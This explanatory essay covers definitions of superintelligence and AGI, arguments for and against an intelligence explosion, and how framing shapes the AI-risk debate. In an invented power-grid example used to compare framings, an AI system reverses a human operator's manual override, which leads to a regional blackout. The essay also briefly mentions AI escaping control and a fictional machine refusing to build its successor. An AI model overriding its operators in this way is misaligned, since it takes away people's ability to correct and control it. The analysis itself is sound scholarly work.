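# Superintelligence, the intelligence explosion and the dispute over how to frame AI risk

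## The terms of the dispute

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain that matters. Nobody has built one, but since the 1960s some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that it might happen quickly, because AI systems that do AI research could produce better AI systems, which would then be better at the research. They call this an intelligence explosion. In the best-known version of the argument, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, humanity could lose control of the resulting superintelligence and die out. In 2023 AI researchers and company heads signed a public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

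Some critics think the argument fails. Others object to the picture of AI as a separate actor with goals of its own, which they say draws attention away from the companies, governments and other people who build and use it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that speculative and human-like conceptions of AI prevail in them. They want researchers to study how AI is embedded in society instead. The two camps often misunderstand each other, partly because they use the same words for different things.

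### Superintelligence, general intelligence and today's models

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The definition leaves open whether such an intellect would be conscious and what it would consist of, which could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community. Although they can do things that no individual can, Bostrom does not count them as intellects, and they do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

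*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar than Bostrom does. It requires a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence should reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is fixed at 2010 because better technology makes people more capable, which would shift the standard. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one first and giving it the problem. A machine that far outperformed every living physicist, with a similar lead in other fields, but could not match the whole physics profession would be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition but not under this one.

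Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a level below superintelligence, at which a system is roughly as capable as a human in all areas. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. Researchers still disagree about which human to use as the standard. Genewein and colleagues use the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult and adapts psychological tests to ten domains, such as reasoning and memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer a profile to a single score. For each of ten faculties, they would measure what share of adults the system outperforms, using a representative sample of those with at least an upper secondary education. A system could then rank near the top in reasoning and below the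 median in learning, and they would expect it to fail at some things that most people can do.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human intelligence as the standard for AGI, on the ground that human cognition is not general either, and favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. People who use different standards may therefore disagree about whether a system is AGI even when they agree on every fact about it.

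By December 2026, AI systems had written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They had also proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. In programming, they had moved Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one language to another in under two weeks, and had found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Genewein and colleagues, who list these results, still place current models below AGI because the models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. They also rule out AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. If models already exceed people at many tasks, the first AGI will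 be superhuman at those tasks from the start, and there may never be a machine that only matches humans.

### Extinction, existential and catastrophic risk

Extinction risk is the chance that everyone dies. Existential risk includes extinction risk and also the chance that humanity permanently loses its prospects, for example through a collapse from which civilization never recovers or a dictatorship that nobody can remove. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves points out that even extinction needs careful definition as a catastrophe. Humanity will die out at some point, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction is catastrophic only if it comes too early.

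Lawmakers define these terms differently. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, Congress limits existential risk to human extinction and uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that seriously harm or set back civilization worldwide. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets a far lower threshold. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a developer's most advanced models could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill specifies that the harm must come from a single incident. "Catastrophic" can therefore refer to harm affecting anywhere from just over 50 people to everyone alive, a number more than a hundred million times larger.

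Both sides of the AI dispute blur the differences between kinds of risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives examples. Among the critics, Joy Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without signalling the shifts, and Aidan Gomez treats "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as the same thing. Among those who warn of the danger, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors use two of these terms without saying how they differ.

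Swoboda and colleagues equate existential risk with extinction for their own purposes, since most of the debate is about extinction. The wider sense of the term is still worth keeping, because the narrow one leaves no name for a future in which people survive but have permanently lost any say over what happens to them.

They also distinguish two routes to extinction. In the first, people cause the disaster by accident or on purpose, for instance when a small group uses AI to design a pathogen. The second route, unlike the first, requires the AI to be something like an actor, since the system itself pursues goals that conflict with human interests and escapes control.

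### Agents and tools

An agent is a system that selects actions in pursuit of goals, though computer scientists have used the word both more loosely and more strictly. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions. The loosest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings and acting on them, which would arguably include a thermostat. A much stricter one, from 2023, requires a system's actions to serve goals consistently over an extended period, without anyone specifying its behavior in advance.

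Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency as a matter of degree along four dimensions: how far a system acts without step-by-step direction, how much it can affect its surroundings, how complex its goals are, and how many kinds of task it can handle. None of these requires a mind like ours. A robot can cross a room and carry out a complicated job without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. This minimal sense of "goal" causes much misunderstanding in the dispute, because readers who are told that an AI system has goals tend to infer that it wants something.

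The usual contrast is with a tool. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize. LessWrong's *Tool AI* explains that it works out a route and displays it, leaving the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought this should be the default picture of advanced AI. According to *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied that AI would not obviously develop that way.

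Whether a present-day AI system is a tool or an agent depends as much on its settings as on the model. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 pieces of software that AI agents can call on (programmers also call these "tools", in a different sense), attributes autonomy to how someone configures a system, regardless of what software it can reach. ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables access. A coding agent such as Claude Code can carry out many steps from one prompt if its user sets it up that way. The same model may therefore answer a question in one window and act for hours in another, depending on how a person configured it.

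### What a framing does

The communication scholar Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame something is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". A full frame includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy, though what it leaves out may matter as much. His example is the Cold War frame in American news, in which a foreign civil war was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the moral judgment and support for the other side was the remedy.

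Entman illustrates the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told people that a disease would probably kill 600 and offered two programs. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72 percent of those who read this version chose the certain option. When the same option was described as "400 people will die", 22 percent chose it. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it has changed any reader's mind, and this applies to everything people say about AI.

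The two versions in that experiment had the same content, but the competing descriptions of AI can report different facts and each be true. The following example is invented to illustrate this.

A regional power company lets an AI system route electricity through its network. The vendor trained the system to keep costs and overload alarms low. One hot evening, the system sends more and more current through an old substation whose heat sensor has failed, so no alarm sounds. The only operator on shift sees the load climbing and switches the substation to manual control. The system treats her command as a disturbance and reverses it. The substation burns out, neighboring lines overload, and two million people lose power for nine hours. After buying the system, the company had cut the night shift from four operators to one, and it had put off replacing the sensor. The vendor had tested the product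 only with working sensors. The regulator had approved it based on the vendor's own report.

Here are two accounts of that evening.

| | The AI system as the actor | The people and organizations as the actors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What went wrong | An AI system overrode a human and blacked out a region | A power company left a region's supply without proper oversight |
| Why | It had learned to avoid alarms, and it found a path where none could sound | The company cut staff and skipped repairs, the vendor tested too little, the regulator did not check |
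| Judgment | The system is unsafe | The company, vendor and regulator were negligent |
| Remedy | Better training goals, tests for unwanted strategies, a shutdown switch that the system cannot reverse | Minimum staffing, independent testing, liability for the vendor, inspections |

The left-hand column is an agent framing, which describes the AI as a separate actor whose conduct is the source of the danger. The right-hand column is an institutional account, which attributes the danger to organizations, incentives and rules.

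The accounts can be compared by changing one thing at a time. If a careful company had run the same system, the sensor would have worked, the alarm would have sounded and the lights would have stayed on that night. But the system would still reverse an operator's commands, and nobody would have found out. If the careless company had run ordinary control software, the operator would probably have succeeded in cutting the load, though the sensor would still have been broken. Each account therefore names a real cause. The remedies also depend on each other more than the table suggests. The vendor has to build the shutdown switch, and the regulator has to require it. An independent tester who has never considered what a system trained to avoid alarms might learn probably won't test for it.

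An agent framing need not involve extinction. An extinction framing presents AI chiefly as a possible end of humanity, and it can do so without treating AI as an agent, as in a warning about terrorists who use AI to build a pathogen. The two framings often appear together in the public debate, but a critic of one may not object to the other.

### Three questions to keep apart

Suppose an engineer at the power company had written to the regulator a year before the blackout, "This system wants to black out the city, and one day it will." Her letter would have explained that training rewarded the system for avoiding alarms, that sensors fail, and that the system could reverse an operator's commands.

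On the whole, her argument was sound, in that her reasons were true and supported her conclusion. She was too confident in saying "One day it will", but the danger was real and she had found the mechanism.

Her description of the system was inaccurate. The blackout was a side effect of keeping alarms down. Nothing in the system's training rewarded a blackout, and the system may have had no representation of the city.

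The facts so far do not settle what effect her letter had. The regulator may have ordered a test, and the company may have brought back its operators. Or the regulator may have spent the year on hearings about machine intentions while the sensor stayed broken, and the company's directors, impressed to own something so powerful, may have ordered a second one. Her reasons are equally good in both cases.

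The answers can also differ in the other direction. A colleague who wrote that the company was relying on a poorly tested product would have described the situation accurately. If he then concluded that the system itself needed no changes, his argument would have been bad, even if his letter helped get the sensor replaced.

People in the dispute often answer two of these questions together. Swoboda and colleagues quote a 2024 interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and then said that focusing on it takes attention away from more important things. Her first remark is about whether the argument is sound, and her second is about its effect on public attention. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't support the other. If a survey found that newspapers neglected biased algorithms in favor of doomsday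 stories, we would learn nothing from it about the odds of doomsday. And even if we had convincing proof of the danger, we still wouldn't know whether alarming headlines were a good way to reduce it.

Soundness and accuracy are harder to separate. An argument that uses "AI systems pursue goals" as a premise loses that premise if the description is wrong. How much this weakens the argument depends on which sense of "goal" it needs. The argument in the engineer's letter still holds without the word "wants", because her reasons mentioned only what training rewarded and what the system could do. An argument that relied on the machine's resentment or ambition would fail if the machine had neither. So a critic who shows that AI systems have no desires still has to check whether the warning depended on them.

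## The argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the argument in a few sentences of a long paper about how brains store and recall meaning. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. From there he reasoned roughly as follows:

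1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. There would therefore be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", although he left step 4 unstated. Steps 1 to 3 are close to true by definition, but step 4 is not, because "better" could mean much better or barely better, and Good did not estimate how long each machine would take to design the next. If each improvement is smaller than the last, the series may level off not far above where it started.

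Good did answer two other objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be a poor investment, but he guessed that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

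Good was more hopeful than most people who now repeat his argument. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

### Chalmers's stricter version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke Good's leap into stages. Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, writes "AI+" for AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

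1. There will be human-level AI within centuries.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries.

Every line of the argument includes the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers defines the term narrowly because the conclusion would be trivially true if defeaters included everything that could prevent superintelligence.

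He gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at over one-half. Whether human-level AI leads to AI+ depends on the method used to build it. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain more exactly only reproduces the same brain. Developers can extend machine learning, however, by improving the algorithm and training for longer.

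The remaining step, from AI+ to AI++, is Good's explosion. Chalmers shows that it needs an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence rises more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If a gain of 10 percent instead allows a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence keeps rising but never gets more than about 21 percent above its starting point. In both cases every machine designs a better one, as Good described.

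Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Turing was not vastly more intelligent, yet he could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance. This makes it plausible that small differences in ability can have large results. But the comparison concerns one invention, and the thesis has to hold for a long series of them, each building on the last.

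In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers pointed out that his argument stipulates that each gain is at least a fixed size, so McDermott would have to show that such gains will not continue. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he suspected the whole argument might depend on.

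He also repeated a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences. In it, a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. A teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and pupils' brains limit how much they can improve in any case. AI designers may escape that limit, since they can change the system that learns. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish Good's conclusion.

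### Returns on reinvested thought

Yudkowsky, who had disputed Karnofsky's picture of AI as a tool, turned the proportionality thesis into a question about investment. An AI can spend its thinking on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which give it more thinking to spend. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks what return it would earn on each round. (Like Chalmers, he quotes Good's famous passage and stops just before the condition about docility.)

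He introduces the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in a reactor produces, on average, k new neutrons by splitting uranium atoms. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. They took that long only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released late. Without these late neutrons, the same k would have doubled the total every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. An AI that improves by rewriting its own software has shorter rounds than one that has to wait for new chip factories.

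Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI, and stresses that the reactor is an illustration and proves nothing about intelligence:

- If k is below 1, there is a "fizzle". Many computing problems require exponentially more effort for each equal step of progress, so an AI that works on itself soon gets almost nothing back. Even millions of machines as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann might achieve little more than one.
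- If k is slightly above 1, there is "combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and AI joins it as one more contributor. Yudkowsky attributes this view, with some hesitation, to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the economy would come to double every month to every year.
- If k is well above 1 and the rounds are short, there is an explosion.

Yudkowsky argues for the explosion partly from human evolution. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* brought large gains in ability, and the next step, to modern humans, did not take ten times as long. He admits this is heavily oversimplified, and it is also evidence about natural selection, which does not find improvements the way an engineer does. His other argument seems better. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers for thousands of years, but they could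 never use them to enlarge or speed up their own brains. An AI could do the equivalent. Past economic growth is therefore a poor guide to the most an AI could achieve, though this doesn't establish the value of k.

### Bostrom's account of takeoff

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has the fullest version of the argument. He begins by distinguishing three forms of superintelligence, which are summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to that part of the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and it improves as they become more numerous or better organized. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do work that is beyond other animals. Bostrom thinks any of them could eventually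 create the others.

Computers already have some advantages over brains. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second. Software is also easy to copy and edit. If a billion copies of a program pooled their memories every hour, each could know whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. These advantages affect how capable machines might eventually become, and Bostrom treats how quickly they might get there as a separate question.

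Bostrom calls the transition "takeoff". It begins when a machine roughly matches a typical adult with the technology of 2014. It ends when the machine is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined, which is closer to the high threshold of Genewein and colleagues than to his 1998 definition. Someone can expect takeoff to begin very late but happen very quickly.

A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, so people have time to train experts, try out different approaches and negotiate treaties. A moderate takeoff takes months or years, in which governments could use the institutions they already have but could hardly build new ones. In a fast takeoff, which takes minutes, hours or days, people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late. Bostrom grants that a fast or moderate takeoff has no precedent "outside myth and religion". The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries,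 and the Agricultural Revolution took longer. He nevertheless considers a slow takeoff improbable, for reasons he organizes around an equation:

**Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort is needed for each gain in intelligence. Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative", since nobody has defined units for any of its terms.

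*Superintelligence 6*, by the researcher Katja Grace (2014), summarizes the rest of the chapter for the same reading group. It explains that Bostrom expects optimization power to rise for two reasons. First, when AI gets close to human level, its success will attract money and researchers. Second, the system may later reach what he calls the crossover, after which its own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's does. From then on, a more intelligent system is also a better AI researcher, so every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one.

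Bostrom also gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low at that stage. A project might lack only one key insight. A system might use the better of two methods, so nobody would notice rapid progress in the weaker one until it overtook the other. People may also misjudge the scale of intelligence. Following Yudkowsky, he thinks the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, so a machine might pass through the whole human range quickly. Once a machine could read well, it could read the entire internet, and its owners could buy it far more hardware.

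Grace did not find the argument convincing. In her reconstruction, it has ten steps and needs several assumptions that Bostrom doesn't state. She thought the most doubtful was that fast progress before the crossover would either explode by itself or soon lead to the crossover. A company can use its own product every day and still be very far from the crossover. For example, if Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times faster. Grace also looked at renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980, and she saw surprisingly little effect on the measures of technical progress she checked.

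The discussion under Grace's summary also contains a good objection to Bostrom's point about reading. A machine would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, because reading is useful long before that. This proved right, as developers trained language models on much of the internet's text while the models were still far below human level, so little of that potential gain remains. The same may be true of hardware, since a project that could gain a lot from cheap hardware would probably have bought it earlier. The strongest remaining reasons are the missing insight, which nobody can rule out, and the growth of effort after the crossover.

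### The same feedback with different results

A small calculation shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Let *I* stand for the system's intelligence, starting at 1, and measure time in months. Suppose that the system does all of its own improving, so that optimization power is proportional to *I*. The growth equation can then take this form:

*dI/dt* = 0.1 × *I*^*p*

The left side is the rate at which intelligence rises. At the start the rate is 0.1, or 10 percent of the initial level per month. How the rate changes after that depends on the exponent *p*, which in turn depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system becomes more intelligent.

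If recalcitrance stays constant, *p* is 1 and intelligence grows exponentially, doubling every 6.9 months. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so that a system with twice the intelligence needs half as much effort for each gain, *p* is 2. The solution is then *I* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*), and intelligence becomes infinite at month 10, when the denominator reaches zero. If recalcitrance rises as the square root of *I*, *p* is 0.5 and each doubling takes longer than the last. If it rises in direct proportion to *I*, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, so *p* is 0 and intelligence rises by the same amount every month.

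| Recalcitrance as *I* rises | *p* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time until *I* = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls as 1/*I* | 2 | 5 months | 2.5 months | 1.25 months | 9.9 months |
| Stays constant | 1 | 6.9 months | 6.9 months | 6.9 months | 3.8 years |
| Rises as the square root of *I* | 0.5 | 8.3 months | 11.7 months | 16.6 months | 15 years |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | 0 | 10 months | 20 months | 40 months | 82.5 years |

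In every row the system improves itself without outside help and puts in more effort as it becomes more intelligent. Self-improvement alone therefore does not imply an explosion. In this model, each doubling takes less time than the last only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. If a hundredfold increase were enough to complete Bostrom's takeoff, the top two rows would be moderate takeoffs and the bottom two slow ones.

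The times in the table also depend on the 0.1. If it were 0.01, every time would be ten times longer. Even the system with *p* = 2 would take more than eight years to run away, and its growth could look slow for most of that period.

It would also be hard to tell early on which row describes reality. After three months, the four systems are at 1.43, 1.35, 1.32 and 1.30, so detecting an explosion in its first months would require a very precise measure of intelligence.

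### What the equation measures

No measure of intelligence has a scale on which doubling is meaningful, so the doublings in the table are meaningless. An IQ score only ranks a person against other people, so it makes no sense to say that someone who scores 140 is twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70.

Chalmers noticed a related problem: if the argument for an explosion works on one scale of intelligence, there will almost certainly be another on which it fails. For example, if an observer of the system with *p* = 2 records 1 − 1/*I* instead of *I*, the new number rises by exactly 0.1 a month and reaches 1 at month 10, even though the machine has done the same things. Chalmers's solution is to allow only scales that roughly fit our intuitions about intelligence. A safer one is to choose a quantity that has a meaning of its own, such as how much research a system completes in a month.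 Researchers can then try to measure *p*, and some have tried by estimating the returns to AI research.

Intelligence may not be a single quantity. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely admiring review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) reports an objection from Hanson, who regards "intelligence" as a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many separate modules. If so, there is no one place to improve it, and Hanson cannot see how one project could get ahead of the rest of the world very quickly. Burnell and colleagues prefer profiles to a single score, which is consistent with Hanson's view.

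Chalmers has a partial answer, because his argument also works without general intelligence. It requires only one ability that amplifies itself. Programming would qualify if better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming. Other abilities would improve rapidly only to the extent that they rise along with that one, and he regards it as an open question how many would. A system could become vastly better at programming and only slightly better at winning wars or making peace. So even an explosion in programming ability would not guarantee the system or its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world.

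Other versions of the argument also produce an infinity like the one at month 10. In 1996 Yudkowsky reasoned that if computing speed doubles for every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers, the doublings will take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so that infinitely many fit into four years. He predicted a singularity by 2021, though Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later gave up both the estimate and the argument from hardware trends.

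No physical process can reach infinite intelligence, because energy is finite and signals cannot travel faster than light. Long before those limits matter, the equation requires improvements to come impossibly fast. When the system with *p* = 2 reaches a thousand times its original intelligence, it has less than four hours to design, build and test a version twice as good. Real growth must at some point become slower than the equation predicts. But Chalmers sees little reason to think that human brains are close to the physical limits, so this slowdown might come only after machines had far surpassed us. The infinity is an artifact of the equation, so its impossibility is not an argument against an intelligence explosion.

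### Benthall's objection

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), Benthall, then at UC Berkeley's School of Information, argues that Bostrom is not justified in assuming low recalcitrance. The paper's growth equation includes effort from both the system and its human developers. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the growth rate approaches a constant and there is no explosion, as in the bottom row of the table. A system may well find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one.

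Bostrom does discuss this possibility, although Benthall writes that he does not. Bostrom says that recalcitrance can rise because the easiest improvements often come first, although some improvements make later ones easier. He compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, in which the edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are quick again because few places remain. He also judges recalcitrance to be high for better diets, schools and organizations. Benthall and Bostrom disagree about whether it will be low for machines at around human level.

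To show that it might not be, Benthall examines prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He models a predicting system as one that starts with some beliefs about which hypotheses are likely and updates them by the rules of probability when data arrive. Four things could improve its predictions. It could calculate its updates more accurately, but only until they are exact. It could calculate faster, but only as fast as its hardware allows. Better starting beliefs would also help, but the system can't intelligently improve them, because they are by definition whatever it has not learned from data. Finally, it could get better data, but to do that it has to interact with the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system can't improve very much by rewriting its own algorithms, and that concern about AI should shift to policy on data access and storage. He grants that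 none of this is decisive.

The best reply is that a limit slows a system only when the system is near it. No calculation can be more accurate than a perfect one, but practical systems rely on approximations, and Benthall gives no estimate of how much better those could get. A system might improve enormously before the limit made any difference. It could also improve by getting more hardware and data, as well as by rewriting its algorithms. Bostrom expects a successful project to buy hardware on a large scale, and a system that earns money or runs experiments can get data too. Benthall answers that the costs of hardware and data may rise as the system needs more of them, which is possible. But his model rules out an explosion only if recalcitrance rises fast enough, and he shows only that it could.

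Yoshua Bengio, who now warns of the danger, had similar doubts in 2015. In an interview that Brundage quotes, he said that AI research might hit a wall because the problems become exponentially more complex. He suggested that human intelligence might face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains. He added that nobody knew enough to offer more than informed guesses.

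Bostrom's main case for a fast or moderate takeoff is still the chapter he published in 2014. In his later work on public policy, he leaves the question open. He assumes that a transition to superintelligence is approaching and asks how governments, technology companies and others should manage it.

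## Whether AI research is feeding back on itself

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on growth rates that nobody has justified. He grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may come close to the human level, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it was hundreds or thousands of times ours.

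Exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion. Something that grows by 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and something that doubles every two years still takes twenty years. Most defenders of the hypothesis therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Thorstad points out that such growth can stop early. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026, but the actual figure for that year is a little over 8 billion.

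He expects AI research to slow down because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting fish back. The first catches are easy, and the remaining fish are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips have kept to Moore's law, a doubling of capacity about every two years, but the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by using far more labor and capital.

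Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits. If one necessary step in research takes a fixed time, faster thinking about the other steps soon stops helping. Chips also cannot shrink forever. He argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders need to provide correspondingly strong evidence. He doesn't say that an explosion is impossible, and his objections don't show that it is. His demand is fair to Good, Chalmers and Bostrom, who had little data to offer. Since 2025, other researchers have tried to supply data.

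### Returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, narrows the question to software. Suppose AI systems do all AI research while the stock of computer chips stays the same, so that progress has to come from better algorithms, training methods and data. If these alone could produce an explosion, the time it takes to build chip factories would not prevent one.

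When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and twice as much research gets done each month. But the next doubling needs more research than the last, because the easy improvements have already been made. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

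If one doubling of effort brings *r* doublings of efficiency, then one doubling of efficiency takes 1/*r* doublings of effort. Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

| *r* | New research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Time for ten doublings if the first takes three months |
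| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 19 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 13 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The three months are an assumption, and whether each doubling takes less or more time than the last depends only on *r*. The threshold, *r* = 1, corresponds to constant recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation. Ideas get harder to find in every row, including the first.

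To estimate whether *r* is above 1 for AI research, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given level of performance halved every 16 months on average between 2012 and 2019. For translation systems, it halved about every 4 to 6 months. For language models, it halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). The price of running a language model of given quality fell faster, halving about every 3.6 months from late 2021, but part of that came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They settled on a halving time of about six months for language models. Research effort had probably taken longer than that to double, which would put *r* above 1.

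The margin is small compared with the uncertainty. If research effort had doubled every ten months, for example, the confidence interval for language models would allow any *r* from 0.7 to 2, which includes both progress that slows down and progress that accelerates sharply. The estimate of *r* may be too low, because the 8-month figure leaves out improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting and fine-tuning. Single innovations of this kind have often been worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. The estimate may also be too high, because researchers made all this progress while their computing power was growing quickly. Some of the apparent return to research effort may really be a return to bigger experiments, and that part would disappear if the stock of chips were fixed.

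Thorstad's best-known example is chips, which doubled in capacity about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen over the same period, research effort had to rise by about the same factor, or a little over four doublings, which makes *r* roughly 5. If chips had been able to do chip research, returns that high would have been more than enough for an explosion, until physical limits stopped it. So a steep fall in research productivity doesn't by itself count against an explosion. Thorstad's drug figures are much worse, though, and AI research may not keep resembling chip research.

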